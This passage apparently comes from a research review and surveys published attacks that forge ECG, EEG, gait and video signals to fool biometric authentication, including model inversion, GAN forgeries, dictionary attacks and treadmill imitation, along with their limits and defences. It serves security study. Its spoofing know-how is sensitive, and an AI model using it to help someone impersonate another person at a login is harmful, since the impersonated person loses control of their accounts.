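The BioForge and dictionary-attack researchers tested injection attacks on systems they had rebuilt themselves. A rebuilt system can be weaker than the original, particularly when it runs on data it was not designed for, and a commercial product might have additional checks. But the developers of these systems published them as good examples of the technology, and there are few products to test instead.

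If a forger can't insert data between a device's sensor and its matcher, they would have to reproduce the signal at the sensor. Eberz and colleagues did this against the Nymi Band, so it is feasible for an ECG. But a forged ECG that barely passes in software may fail once a real sensor distorts it.

BioForge's source signals were also unusually favourable to the attacker. The victim's pulse was recorded in the same session as the ECG used for the template, so the heart was in much the same condition for both. A leaked pulse recording might be months old and taken while the victim was jogging. ECG systems have trouble recognising even the genuine user after a few months, so a forgery based on old data would probably do worse than the published figures.

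Because of these limitations, the exact success rates are a poor guide to the risk for any future product. The results still weaken the claim that heart signals are safe because they are secret. Anyone who relies on that secrecy has to keep the pulse and other heart signals private as well as the ECG, and perhaps high-quality video too.

### Why a low error rate did not mean a secure system

In the experiments, systems that were better at telling people apart were not consistently harder to fool. Krish and colleagues found that two of their ECG systems, Deep-ECG and ECGXtractor, had similar EERs but accepted forgeries at very different rates. In the dictionary attack, ECGIoT had the lowest EER but was the easiest to fool, while Deep-ECG had the highest EER and was the hardest to fool.

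This is because the EER measures how well a system separates real people's heartbeats from one another. A network can do this using any features that differ between the people in the test. Its data contains only real heartbeats, so it doesn't have to learn what a heartbeat cannot look like. The network may therefore place many artificial signals very close to someone's template even though no heart would produce them. Ordinary impostors never submit such signals, so the signals don't affect the EER.

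How well a system resists a converted signal also depends on which features it uses. Two systems can have the same EER even if one recognises people mainly by their heart rhythm and the other by the fine shape of the QRS complex. A stolen pulse recording reveals the rhythm but little about the QRS complex, so an ECG forged from it is much more likely to fool the system that relies on rhythm.

Krish and colleagues do not explain why Deep-ECG and ECGXtractor differed so much. One possible reason is that ECGXtractor combines several heartbeats into one typical beat before comparing it with the template, while Deep-ECG uses eight consecutive beats. Combining beats could smooth away the flaws in a forgery, just as averaging helped Li and colleagues' forged pulses.

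## Can brain signals be forged?

Researchers have been attacking brainwave authentication with artificial signals since at least 2013, and they have often succeeded in software tests. Some of the successful forgeries looked nothing like the target's EEG. In other tests, forgery was unnecessary because the system already accepted most strangers. An attacker may not need a faithful copy of one person's brain activity, which software still cannot reliably produce.

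In 2019, Zhang and colleagues called a person's EEG "virtually impossible for an imposter to mimic", but few people had checked. Thompson and Bae (2026) point out in *Attacks on Electroencephalogram Authentication* that most studies measure how accurately a system identifies people and don't rigorously test what happens when somebody manipulates the signal.

### Rest, images and imagined movement

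How easily a forgery succeeds depends partly on whether people are resting, watching a rapid series of images or imagining a movement while the electrodes record them. Resting is easiest for the user, but nothing happens at a known moment, so the system can only compare the rhythms it finds. Images appear at known times, so the system can line up the brain's responses to them. Imagining a hand movement weakens certain rhythms over the part of the brain that controls that hand, and the exact place and pattern differ from person to person.

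### From guided guessing to inverted networks

*On the vulnerability of an EEG-based biometric system to hill-climbing attacks* (Maiorana, Hine and colleagues, 2013) studies an attacker who can see the similarity score after each try. The attacker submits a synthetic template, changes it and keeps the changes that raise the score. The paper compares several search methods by how often they succeed and how many tries they take. It also looks for ways to make the system more resistant without reducing its ability to recognise people. An obvious precaution is to hide the score, since a plain yes or no gives the attacker much less guidance.

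Sadeghi, Sohankar and colleagues (2018) argued in *A novel spoofing attack against electroencephalogram-based security systems* that the features EEG matching software uses may be much less chaotic than the signal they are extracted from. This challenges a common argument for EEG, that brain activity is too chaotic to reproduce. They estimated how much information common features contain and used the estimates to generate artificial feature values directly. After trying five kinds of features and six classifiers, they concluded that such values could pass as genuine brain signals. However, an attacker would have to insert the values after the feature extraction step, deep inside the system.

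In *Faking it, Making it*, Piplani, Merrill and Chuang (2018) used generative adversarial networks (GANs) both to fool brain-based authentication and to improve it.

The most complete success so far was against deep networks. Instead of a template, some systems store a neural network for each user, trained to tell that user from everybody else. Several researchers had considered this safe because the network seemed to hide the original recordings. Wang, Yin and Hu (2024) disproved this in *Cancellable Deep Learning Framework for EEG Biometrics* with an attack called model inversion. They trained a generator to turn random noise into signals that the stored network would score highly. Their attacker could see the network's confidence scores but had no EEG from the user.

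Researchers attacked the networks used to authenticate 36 people, 15 recorded while watching film clips and 21 at rest. In every case, the network accepted all 1,000 forged signals in the final test.

Training each generator took about ten million trial signals, far more than any login would allow. But Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has stolen the device that stores the network and can access the network directly, bypassing any limit on login attempts.

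The forged signals did not resemble the user's brain activity. In the example Wang and colleagues show, the strength of the rhythms across the scalp and the links between electrodes both differed visibly from the real ones. The network probably accepted the forgeries because, like the ECG systems fooled by artificial heartbeats, it had trained only on real signals. A separate check that the signal looks like EEG might catch such forgeries. Wang and colleagues propose a network that the system can revoke and replace after an attack.

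### Thinking the same thing

People may also be able to impersonate each other without software. In *I Can Think Like You! Towards Reaction Spoofing Attack on Brainwave-based Authentication*, Chiu, Meng and Li examined a screen lock that shows pictures and checks whether the user's brain reacts to each one as familiar or unfamiliar. They suspected the lock was weak because many people recognise the same things. When they showed 88 people a picture of an ordinary computer desktop, all but four found something familiar in it.

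They then recorded 37 students looking at pictures of their own campus and at obscure pictures from the internet. The classifier could tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, but it could not tell the students apart when they had the same reaction. In a first test with four students, it tended to label all of them as the same person. With all 37, one student had a more than 50% chance of passing as others.

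Chiu and colleagues call this a reaction spoofing attack, but the students only looked at pictures and did not try to imitate anyone. The results show that this classifier was bad at recognising people, so a zero-effort impostor would often have got in. They don't contradict Fallahi and colleagues, who know of no case in which deliberate imitation helped. Reactions to pictures may still be useful for recognising people. BrainNet, for example, had low error rates with P300 responses.

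### Altering somebody else's recording

In September 2026, Tapal and Bagley compared all three recording conditions under attack. They used six public datasets, two for each condition, and tested eyes-open and eyes-closed recordings separately, which made eight tests.

The paper's attacker takes an EEG recording, alters it and submits it under the target's name. The recording can come from anybody, including people the system has never enrolled, although the abstract describes the recordings as stolen, which suggests that they come from the target. The attacker learns only whether the system accepted each try.

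The main attack chooses among eight types of alteration, such as adding noise, rearranging the recording in time or changing how strongly the electrodes' signals vary together. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying every type and then returning more and more often to those that earn higher rewards. Small alterations earn a higher reward than large ones. The attacker gets 1,000 tries for each recording session.

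These results are for the simplest system, which compares each sample with an average template. Tapal and Bagley set its threshold so that it refused about 10% of genuine attempts.

| Condition | People | EER | Strangers' unaltered recordings accepted | Altered recordings accepted | Attacker lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: faces | 15 | 15.4% | 10.3% | 13.5% | +3.2 |
| Images: letters | 15 | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.2% | +5.1 |
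| Rest, first dataset, eyes open | 20 | 38.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% | −3.4 |
| Rest, first dataset, eyes closed | 20 | 34.5% | 81.2% | 76.0% | −5.2 |
| Rest, second dataset, eyes open | 20 | 49.2% | 89.6% | 85.7% | −3.9 |
| Rest, second dataset, eyes closed | 20 | 39.1% | 84.2% | 78.8% | −5.4 |
| Imagined movement, first dataset | 20 | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Imagined movement, second dataset | 20 | 7.6% | 7.4% | 5.4% | −2.0 |

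At rest, the system accepted 81% to 90% of strangers, so an attacker would rarely need to forge a signal. The lift was negative because all eight alterations change the signal and the attacker in the experiment had to use one, whereas a real attacker would leave the recording alone. It is not evidence that the system resisted the attack. A stricter threshold would not make the system secure either. At the EER, it would still accept 35% to 49% of strangers and refuse the same share of genuine users.

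Tapal and Bagley submitted brain recordings from people watching images or imagining movements to systems whose users had enrolled at rest. The systems accepted 46% of these recordings, compared with about 60% of recordings made at rest. Tapal and Bagley first had to adjust the recordings to match the enrolled ones. Without one of those adjustments, the systems accepted none.

For reactions to images, the attack raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. That average understates how much the attack can help, because it covers all 1,000 tries, including those spent on alterations that turned out to be useless. With the most successful type of alteration, the attacker got in 18% of the time with faces and 34% with letters, increases of about 8 and 23 points. Those figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, since nobody knows in advance which type will do best.

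Altered recordings of brain activity during imagined movement mostly failed to get past the system. It never accepted an altered recording from the first dataset, and it was slightly less likely to accept recordings from the second after they were altered.

### Generative attackers

Tapal and Bagley also tested two generative attackers, again with 1,000 tries each. One was a variational autoencoder that learned only from acceptances and refusals. The other was a GAN that had more information, because it could use enrolment data to build its own imitation of the system's scoring. Both learned what to add to an existing recording rather than generating EEG from scratch.

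The simplest system accepted forgeries no more often than strangers' signals at rest, and less often with images, where it accepted at most 3% of the forgeries. The GAN had one modest success with imagined movement on the second dataset, where it succeeded 11.4% of the time. Most of those successes came from six of the 20 people, for whom it succeeded 14% to 62% of the time. It never succeeded for ten others.

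The results were very different for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between each user and everyone else. It told people apart very well by their reactions to images, with EERs of 1.0% and 1.4%. The slot-machine attack succeeded only about 1% of the time, but the generative attackers succeeded 19% to 20% of the time. The threshold was meant to be stricter than the one at the EER, so the system should have accepted hardly any strangers. Nearly all of that 19% to 20% is therefore probably lift, much more than the 3 to 5 points in the main results.

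The attack's average success rate was 20%, but the rates varied between people by almost as much as is mathematically possible for that average. The attack therefore probably worked nearly every time on about three of the 15 people and almost never on the rest. If so, limiting the number of attempts might do little to protect the people who are vulnerable.

The alterations in these forgeries added 32% to 48% of the original signal's strength, compared with 5% to 6% at rest, so a separate detector might catch them. Tapal and Bagley suggest checking whether the electrodes' signals vary together in an unusual way, but did not build such a detector.

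### Why strangers got in at rest

The cause is how tightly each person's recordings cluster. As an invented example, suppose a user's own recordings score from 0.50 to 0.90 against the user's template and other people's score from 0.45 to 0.85, with all scores in each range equally likely. To accept 90% of the user's own recordings, the system needs a threshold of 0.54, which about 78% of strangers will also pass. This is roughly what happened at rest, where one person's recordings differed from each other about as much as from other people's.

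Now suppose the user's recordings score between 0.80 and 0.90 and everyone else's between 0.45 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.81 accepts nine in ten genuine attempts and no strangers. To get in, an attacker has to raise the score of even the highest-scoring stranger's recording by 0.06. The recordings of imagined movement were more like this example. Their clusters were compact and far apart, and the alterations were too weak to push a recording from one to another.

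Tapal and Bagley conclude that the choice of task largely determines how secure an EEG system is, before anyone trains a classifier. Their results suggest that the choice of features matters just as much. When they left out the logarithmic transformation, the EER for imagined movement rose from about 7% to about 32%, and the system accepted 72% to 81% of strangers, nearly as many as it did with resting brain activity. The underlying brain activity was the same, but whether it formed compact clusters depended on how the software measured it.

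Longer recordings may also have favoured imagined movement. Its samples lasted four seconds, compared with about 0.65 seconds for images and rest, and a longer sample gives a steadier estimate of how the electrodes vary together. Repeating the comparison with samples of equal length would test this. Sample length can't explain why images did better than rest, however, since those samples were equally short.

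### Should anyone use EEG recorded at rest?

Tapal and Bagley advise against any use of resting EEG for authentication. This is clearly right for systems like theirs, but other systems have done better. Wang and colleagues tested people at rest with two-second samples from a 14-electrode headset, and their unprotected deep network had an EER of 5% to 10% within a session. When they enrolled people in two sessions and tested them in a third, the EER rose to 27% to 34%. So resting EEG can perform fairly well within one session and still be too unreliable for a login on another day.

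The other two conditions also performed much worse over time in Tapal and Bagley's tests. When they enrolled people in one session and tested them in a later one, the EER rose from about 15% to 31–34% for faces, and from 7.6% to 35% for imagined movement. The attack on imagined movement still succeeded only about 5% of the time, which they take as a sign that its resistance lasts. That reading is generous, because a system with an EER of 35% can keep out nearly all strangers only by refusing more than a third of genuine attempts, and a system that refuses many of its own users will naturally refuse forgeries too.

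There are other reasons to be careful with these results:

- Each test had only 15 or 20 people. This is common in the field, where, according to *NeuroIDBench* (2024), most studies have far fewer than 50, but it makes the averages uncertain.
- Tapal and Bagley left out deep networks, partly because these tend to memorise small amounts of training data. The most accurate EEG systems, such as BrainNet and NeuroShield, are deep networks, so their resistance to this attack is unknown.
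- The classifiers that learn a boundary had trained on earlier recordings of the same people who later played the impostors, so the EERs of about 1% are probably too good.
- A third classifier accepted almost no forgeries in the image tests, but it also refused 79% of genuine attempts on one dataset and 52% on the other. Its apparent resistance means little.

Tapal and Bagley also did not test the simplest attack, replaying the target's own recording. The recording's features should match the template about as well as a fresh sample's would, so the attack would probably succeed unless the system could tell that the recording was old. They suggest showing new images at every login for this reason.

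### Can software generate a particular person's EEG?

Tapal and Bagley write that realistic synthesis of one person's EEG in fine detail "remains an open problem", so their attackers altered existing recordings instead. If that is true, EEG has an advantage over the voice, which software can clone from a few seconds of speech. But the only source they cite is a 2018 paper on EEG-GAN, a system that generated the signal of a single electrode, whereas their claim concerns how the signals of many electrodes vary together. The paper is also eight years old, so it may be out of date.

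Researchers have done plenty of work on EEG generators since then. You, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Electroencephalogram Acquisition*, reviewed 72 papers on them, and *Synthetic Data Generation for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists models for imagined movement, P300 responses, imagined speech and seizure prediction. Because EEG is expensive to collect, most of this research aims to enlarge training data with artificial recordings rather than to forge a person's signals. Developers usually judge a generator by whether its recordings make another program more accurate, which they can do without capturing what is distinctive about any individual.

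Farahzadi, Ansarinia and Kekecs (2025) provide the best test of Tapal and Bagley's claim in *A Deep Generative Model for Resting-State EEG Synthesis and Transferable Representation Learning*. They trained a GAN on 16 minutes of resting EEG from each of 202 people, using eight electrodes. The generator received a code identifying the person to imitate, so they could compare each artificial recording with that person's real EEG.

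Averaged over everyone, the strengths of the different rhythms in the artificial EEG correlated very closely with the real ones (0.96 to 0.98). But the averages can match even if the generator gives everyone much the same EEG, as happened with pulses reconstructed from video.

Farahzadi and colleagues therefore also checked whether people whose real EEGs differed a lot had artificial EEGs that differed a lot. A perfect generator would score 1. Theirs scored 0.70 for the strength of the rhythms, 0.54 to 0.63 for how the electrodes vary together, and only 0.20 to 0.42 for the links between electrodes at particular frequencies. The score for how the electrodes vary together is the most relevant here, because Tapal and Bagley's systems compare people in nearly the same way.

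Farahzadi and colleagues also compared each person with their own artificial copy. The two looked almost identical, but the similarity fell markedly once the researchers removed what all the participants had in common. They concluded that the generator only partially captured individual "fingerprints".

Other recent generators don't change this picture much:

- *Synthetic EEG Generation using Diffusion Models for Motor Imagery Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model whose artificial signals closely match the real ones. But it fills in some electrodes using the others from the same recording, so an attacker would already need most of the recording.
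- *Cognitive Energy Modeling for Neuroadaptive Human-Machine Systems using EEG and WGAN-GP* (2026) checked whether artificial EEG changed in the same direction as the real person's when the task changed. It did for seven of ten people. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 17% of the time.
- *MindPilot* (2026) uses networks that predict a brain's response to a given image, and *A Dataset Generation Scheme Based on Video2EEG-SPGN-Diffusion for SEED-VD* (2025) generates EEG to go with video clips. Neither set out to fool an authentication system, but both bear on whether fresh images will remain a good defence.

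Tapal and Bagley's statement still seems true in 2026, although their source for it is out of date. Generators can produce EEG that looks human and partly resembles a particular person's, but none has been shown to copy an individual's EEG in detail.

This protects users less than it may appear to, because a forgery only has to score above the threshold. Nobody seems to have tested how many of Farahzadi and colleagues' artificial recordings an authentication system would accept. A partial likeness would be more than enough for a system that already accepts 80% of strangers. Wang and colleagues' forgeries had no visible likeness to the user's signals and still passed every time.

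Farahzadi and colleagues' generator also cannot imitate someone new without a recording of their EEG, because it learned its code for each person from that person's EEG. An attacker who had such a recording could often just replay it. A generator would be more useful for producing many different versions of the signal, or a response to something the target never saw.

### Getting hold of someone's EEG

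Brain activity is much harder to steal than a face or a voice. Wang and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could record a person's EEG secretly or from a distance, because recording it requires their cooperation. In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi and colleagues go further and assume that an attacker cannot impersonate a victim, since nobody can see a person's EEG by looking over their shoulder.

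That assumption covers watching someone but not stealing a file. Once recorded, the signal is ordinary data. The headset in Chiu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, saved its recordings in a common spreadsheet format. Tapal and Bagley suggest that an attacker might compromise the recording device or access an earlier session. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a 2026 review of security for devices that read the brain, Bagley, Rose and colleagues add that someone could tamper with a device's hardware or built-in software before it reaches its owner, or during a routine update. These are known risks for electronics in general, and the review reports no case of anyone exploiting them to steal EEG for a login.

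For now, the small market for EEG headsets probably protects brain signals better than the skull does. Most people have never had an EEG, and those who have usually had it in a hospital or a laboratory. You et al. complain that very few EEG datasets are open to researchers, and the public ones normally omit names. If people began wearing headsets every day for games, work or meditation, many companies would hold their recordings. A headset maker could then leak thousands of people's EEGs at once, just as a hospital can leak ECGs.

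Such a leak might also become more harmful with time. Bagley and colleagues warn that attackers may collect brain recordings now because future software will extract more from them. They cite a study that identified more than 50 kinds of mental process in brain scans archived by other researchers for unrelated purposes. For authentication, however, a leaked recording will gradually match its owner's template less well if the owner keeps re-enrolling, because EEG drifts. But if the system keeps the old template, a recording from around the time of enrolment could match it better than the owner's EEG does years later.

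## Can a walk be imitated or generated?

Almost everyone walks past cameras, so a forger can study a person's walk far more easily than their brain activity. Reproducing the walk is harder than studying it, because walking depends on the whole body.

Fooling a camera system requires a different forgery from fooling the motion sensors in a phone or watch. A walk can look right on video and still produce the wrong sensor readings, so results for one kind of system are weak evidence about the other.

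People who tried to copy someone's walk by watching it have rarely fooled motion sensors. One imitator who trained on a treadmill, guided by sensor readings, got about a quarter of samples accepted. Generated silhouettes have matched a chosen person about half the time in tests against current camera systems, but only when researchers fed them directly to the software.

### Copying a walk by eye

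*Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) reviews early attempts to fool wearable sensors by imitating someone's walk. Davrondzhon Gafurov and colleagues ran the first tests, with 22 people in 2006 and 100 in 2007. Their systems had error rates of 16% and 13%, and deliberate imitation did not raise either. An impostor had a better chance of being accepted if they were the same gender as the target or already had the most similar walk in the database.

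Those imitators had hardly practised, so Bendik Mjaaland and colleagues trained theirs. They chose one target and six imitators from 50 volunteers and gave each imitator five sessions of about an hour, with videos, scores and advice. None fooled the system. They improved up to a personal limit and then stopped, and some got worse because practice made their walk mechanical. Another imitator trained for about 60 hours over six weeks and reached several plateaus, but the data were too uncertain to show whether more training would have worked.

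In Mjaaland's study, some imitators' walks looked almost identical to the target's while their sensor readings were still far off. Numerical feedback helped the imitators more than video did.

Trained mime artists also failed to imitate other people's walks well enough to pass gait authentication. In 2017 Muhammad Muaaz and René Mayrhofer had five of them walk beside their targets for ten minutes and then practise with live feedback. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) reports that the best attempt reached a 25% match, when the system required 50%.

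A 2007 student project by Øyvind Stang had more promising results for attackers. Thirteen people tried to imitate a target's walk while watching live plots of their own sensor readings, and some occasionally exceeded a 50% match. But Stang used only one target and measured success by a simple correlation, which a real authentication system might not accept.

### Training on a treadmill

In 2015 Rajesh Kumar, Vir Phoha and Anshumali Jain had an imitator try to match the readings recorded by a target's phone, rather than the look of the target's walk. The imitator walked on a treadmill, which makes it easier to hold a steady pace and change one thing at a time. After each attempt, the researchers compared the imitator's readings with the target's and suggested a change in speed, step length, step width or thigh lift.

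Eighteen people walked along a corridor for about two minutes with a phone in their right trouser pocket, and did so again two or three days later. One imitator then learned to copy each person's walk in turn. The text of Kumar, Isik and Phoha's later paper gives the imitator's false acceptance rate (FAR) as 43.66%, but the rates in its table for five classifiers average 38.3%. Both figures are more than 30 percentage points above the 5.7% FAR for ordinary impostors.

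In the 2015 attack, the imitator had the unrealistic advantage of training on the same features that the system checked. For the 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues built systems that were harder to fool, with up to four motion sensors, six kinds of classifier and a different set of features for each user. They tested these systems on the 2015 recordings, so the study was not an independent replication. The average FAR rose from 4% for ordinary impostors to 26% for the imitator.

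The most accurate classifier was again not the safest against imitation. It was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each sample with the most similar stored ones, and it accepted only 2% of ordinary impostors' samples but 41% of the imitator's. Using all four sensors instead of the accelerometer alone cut the FAR for ordinary impostors from 4% to 2% but left it at 24% for the imitator. This makes sense because all the sensors in a phone measure the same walk, so someone who reproduces it also reproduces much of what each sensor records.

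The imitator's success depended heavily on the target. The false acceptance rate was 61% for one of the most vulnerable users and 0% for one of the least. The imitator met the training goal in fewer than ten rounds for some targets but still had not met it after forty for others. The difficult targets differed most from the imitator in height and weight, so an attacker might have to recruit someone with roughly the same build as the target.

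The 4% baseline is probably too low, because each system was trained on data from the ordinary impostors but not from the imitator. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the imitator passed when walking normally, so some of the 22-point increase may not come from imitation.

The rates also apply to single ten-second samples, not whole logins. If a system required five accepted samples in a row, and the samples were independent, an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of getting in at a 26% rate and an 8% chance at a 61% rate. The real chances would be higher because samples from one continuous walk resemble each other, but a longer check should still make the attack harder.

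### A dictionary of walks

Training someone to imitate each new target takes a lot of work. Kumar and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by recording many different walks in advance. An attacker would find the recorded walk closest to the target's and ask the person who produced it to walk that way again. Unlike the ECG dictionary attack, which used artificial heartbeats, this attack used only recordings of real people.

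Nine people of varied age and build walked on a treadmill in 16 to 21 different ways each, which produced 178 walks. The researchers tested these against the accounts of 55 users, with five kinds of classifier and every combination of four sensors. The average FAR was 6% for ordinary impostors and 59% for the dictionary. (The paper also mentions a rise to 32–40%, but those figures match its averages of false acceptances and false rejections.)

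The 59% figure counts only the most successful of the 178 walks against each user, which the researchers found by trying them all. An attacker wouldn't know which walk to use, and a phone that locked after a few failures would stop them long before they found it. The paper proposes choosing a walk by its similarity to a stolen recording, but doesn't test how often that would succeed. The comparison with 6% is also unfair, because 6% is the average stranger's success rate, and the best of 178 strangers would do much better.

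Vulnerability varied sharply between users, which the average doesn't show. With all four sensors and the most resistant classifier, none of the 178 walks raised the FAR for 18 of the 55 users. For the other 37, at least one walk had a FAR of 50% or more. Physical resemblance didn't explain the difference, contrary to the 2020 result. That result came from a single imitator, so it is still unclear how much build matters.

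In the study, readings from the same person walking in the same way overlapped by more than 85%, which was higher than the overlap between readings from different ways of walking. This suggests that people could reproduce their entries, at least with a treadmill to set the pace, but nobody in the study repeated a walk to open a locked phone.

### Inputs that nobody walked

An attacker who can inject data behind the sensors may not need to imitate or generate a walk. In 2020 Benjamin Zhao, Hassan Asghar and Mohamed Ali Kaafar showed that gait authentication systems often accept random numbers in place of gait features. On the dataset the researchers used, the systems accepted about 16% of random inputs, slightly more than the 14.5% from real impostors.

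Mo and Kumar (2022) explain in *iCTGAN* that the gait classifiers learn from too few people to cover the range of possible inputs. They can therefore accept a wide range of inputs that no real walk would produce, much as ECG systems accepted artificial heartbeats that no heart would produce.

One remedy is to fill those areas with artificial examples labelled as impostors during training. Zhao and colleagues generated noise around the real user's samples. Mo and Kumar instead trained a GAN on other people's gait data to produce more varied impostors, a method they call iCTGAN. They compared the two defences on three accelerometer datasets, averaging the results over four classifiers.

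| Device | Users | Random inputs accepted, no defence | With added noise | With iCTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at the waist | 30 | 12% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Phone in a pocket | 55 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Watch | 40 | 7.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% |

If a system accepted 12% of random inputs, the chance that at least one of five independent inputs would get in would be 47%. At a 0.75% acceptance rate, it would be about 4%. The defence had little effect on ordinary accuracy in most cases, although one neural network's average error on the watch data rose to 13.7%.

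Mo and Kumar tested iCTGAN only against random inputs. Imitated walks are a different problem because they come from real bodies and may be close to the target's own samples. Training on extra impostor examples in that range could also make the system reject the target. The paper on the dictionary attack came a year later and still listed training on generated data as something to investigate.

### Early forgeries of video

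To fool a camera system, a forger has to produce a moving figure rather than sensor readings. In 2019 Meijuan Jia and colleagues used GANs to make video sequences that a gait recogniser would attribute to a chosen person. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that they succeeded 82% of the time on average.

That attack changed every frame, but He and colleagues showed that changing a few can be enough. They attacked GaitSet, then one of the best recognisers, which treats a walk as an unordered set of silhouettes. They used a GAN to generate replacement silhouettes that still looked like a walking person, then adjusted them until GaitSet produced the result they wanted.

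When one frame in 40 was replaced with an adjusted frame from the GAN, GaitSet identified the walker as the chosen target 15% to 23% of the time, depending on whether the walker had a bag or a coat. With one frame in ten, the rate was 66% to 69%. Swapping in real frames of other people or unadjusted GAN frames had little effect on GaitSet's accuracy, so the attack depended on the adjustment.

Stopping a system from recognising somebody is much easier than making it recognise them as a particular other person. Adding three adjusted silhouettes to a 30-frame sequence made GaitSet, a gait-recognition model, identify the wrong person 96% of the time. That would help someone avoid surveillance, but logging in as another person requires a match to that specific person.

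The attackers had full access to GaitSet's network, which a real attacker might not have. Silhouettes made to confuse GaitSet only reduced the accuracy of GaitGAN, an older type of recogniser that averages a whole walk into one image, from 52.2% to 49.1%. He and colleagues conclude that averaging protects a system against a few bad frames. That is plausible, but they had no access to GaitGAN when they made the silhouettes, so the test doesn't show how well GaitGAN would resist an attack designed for it.

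### Current generators and recognisers

Recognisers have improved since then, and diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making video. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an up-to-date test of impersonation, although its purpose was privacy. It was meant to let hospitals and researchers share silhouettes of people walking without revealing the walkers' identities.

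Duan and colleagues altered a real silhouette sequence with a ready-made video diffusion model so that two gait recognisers would score it as less like the original walker and more like a chosen target. They then tested the result on a third recogniser, which the method had not used and which was trained on different data. This test is more realistic than He and colleagues' because the forger knows nothing about the system under attack.

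The researchers made 120 altered sequences from 15 walkers, aimed at two targets. The recogniser's closest match was the target 56.7% of the time for DeepGaitV2, 53.3% for SwinGait and 32.5% for GaitBase, an average of 47.5%. When the researchers altered the sequences only to make them less like the original walker, the closest match was never the target, so nearly all of the 47.5% came from deliberate impersonation.

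This does not show that a login would succeed, because the test was identification, and the closest match might not pass a verification threshold. The average covers only two targets and could be quite different for other people. Success fell when the walker and the target differed in camera angle or clothing. Altering 30 frames, roughly a second of video, took about three minutes, so the method could not have disguised someone live.

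The altered figures kept most of the original walker's body shape and movement, so they were not faithful copies of the target's walk either. The main differences were small changes to the outline, including the shape of the head. As with some of the forged brain signals, the software matched the altered figures to the target even though a person might not see the resemblance.

Other researchers have tried to copy individual walks accurately, mainly to train better gait recognition systems. For *BarbieGait*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded 521 volunteers walking in front of six synchronised cameras. They gave each volunteer a virtual double with the same limb lengths, body measurements and joint movements, then dressed the double in 100 different outfits. The doubles' joints were on average 12.2 millimetres from those of the real people.

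The virtual doubles evidently kept something individual about each person's walk. With clean silhouettes, a recogniser picked the right double 91.2% of the time despite changes of clothes. Training on the doubles also raised another recogniser's accuracy on real footage from 94.8% to 95.8%. But these experiments only matched the doubles with each other or used them as training data, so they don't show whether a system enrolled on a real person would accept that person's double, as an impostor would need it to.

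Cai and colleagues plan to release the synthetic data without faces or the original images. The volunteers consented to research use, but if the doubles are as faithful as the team intends, the way a double walks might still identify the volunteer it was based on.

Generators that need less than six cameras' worth of data are also improving:

- *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* uses a person's identity features to guide a generator of gait sequences, but also relies on visual details from the original sequence. Its aim is more accurate recognition.
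- *IAM* (2026) generates movement and body shape together, following a description or reference images of a person. Producing a plausible walk for somebody of that build is easier than reproducing the habits of one individual.
- *Diffusion-Based Generation of Gait Trajectories* (2026) generates leg movements from a few body landmarks and a chosen step length. That gives control over the walk, but not necessarily over whose walk it is.

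None of this work measures how often a current recogniser accepts a faithful, generated copy of a particular person's walk. The parts needed for such a test now exist, so the lack of a result is not evidence that gait is safe. Shen and colleagues noted in their survey that forging a gait is harder than making one convincing picture, because the forgery has to preserve identity and stay consistent from frame to frame. Video generators have been getting better at this.

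### Easy to film, harder to present

Samples of a person's gait are easier to get than samples of any other signal from the body, so gait most fully meets the first of the four conditions under which synthesis weakens a biometric, access to samples. Cameras can film a walk from farther away than a face, at low resolution and without the person's cooperation. Shen and colleagues note that people can cover their faces with masks or sunglasses but can't easily hide how they walk, and that ordinary street videos online show many passers-by.

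Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad conclude the opposite, that gait is difficult to forge because cameras can record it discreetly. Discreet recording may catch a suspect who doesn't know they are being watched, but it doesn't stop an impostor at a login, who knows when to imitate the target's walk. It also makes it easier for the impostor to record that walk unnoticed.

Motion-sensor readings are harder for an attacker to obtain, since a film of someone walking doesn't directly contain them. But Kumar, Isik and Phoha note that apps could read a phone's motion sensors without asking permission. Mo and Kumar also cite a way to protect gait-derived encryption keys from attackers who film the wearer, so video probably reveals at least part of what the sensors measure.

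The lack of tests on faithful copies shows that software only partly meets the second condition, generating a particular person's signal. This may not matter much for sensor-based systems, because a trained person can imitate the target's walk instead.

Gait gets most of its protection from the third condition, the need for a route into the system. The operator of a street or airport camera controls the camera and its data, so a forger who can't break into that data path has to have someone walk past the camera. A generated silhouette doesn't help with that. Shen and colleagues describe attacks at the camera as relatively unexplored, so there is little evidence about how well a disguise or a trained imitator would work. If a bank instead asked customers to film themselves walking at home, an impostor would control the camera, and gait would have the same weakness as a selfie check.

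With a phone or watch, the attacker normally needs the device itself, as with face unlock. They can then carry it while they walk, without tampering with the software. If the attacker has learned to imitate the owner's gait on a treadmill, the sensors still record a living person's real movements, so checking that the data came from the phone's own sensors would not expose the attack.

A leaked gait is also hard to replace. Mjaaland's volunteers couldn't adopt another person's walk even after hours of coaching, and a victim would probably find it just as hard to adopt a new one.

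## Does a visible pulse prove that a face on video is live?

A pulse in a video is evidence that somebody's heart was beating when a camera filmed them. It doesn't show that the person is there now, or that the face on the screen is theirs. Face-swapped videos can carry the pulse of the person whose face was replaced, which undermines researchers' hope that a pulse would distinguish real faces from synthesized ones. Some detectors that were meant to find a heartbeat also turned out to rely on other clues.

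A pulse check is a form of liveness detection, so it looks for a living person, whoever that is.

### How a camera picks up a pulse

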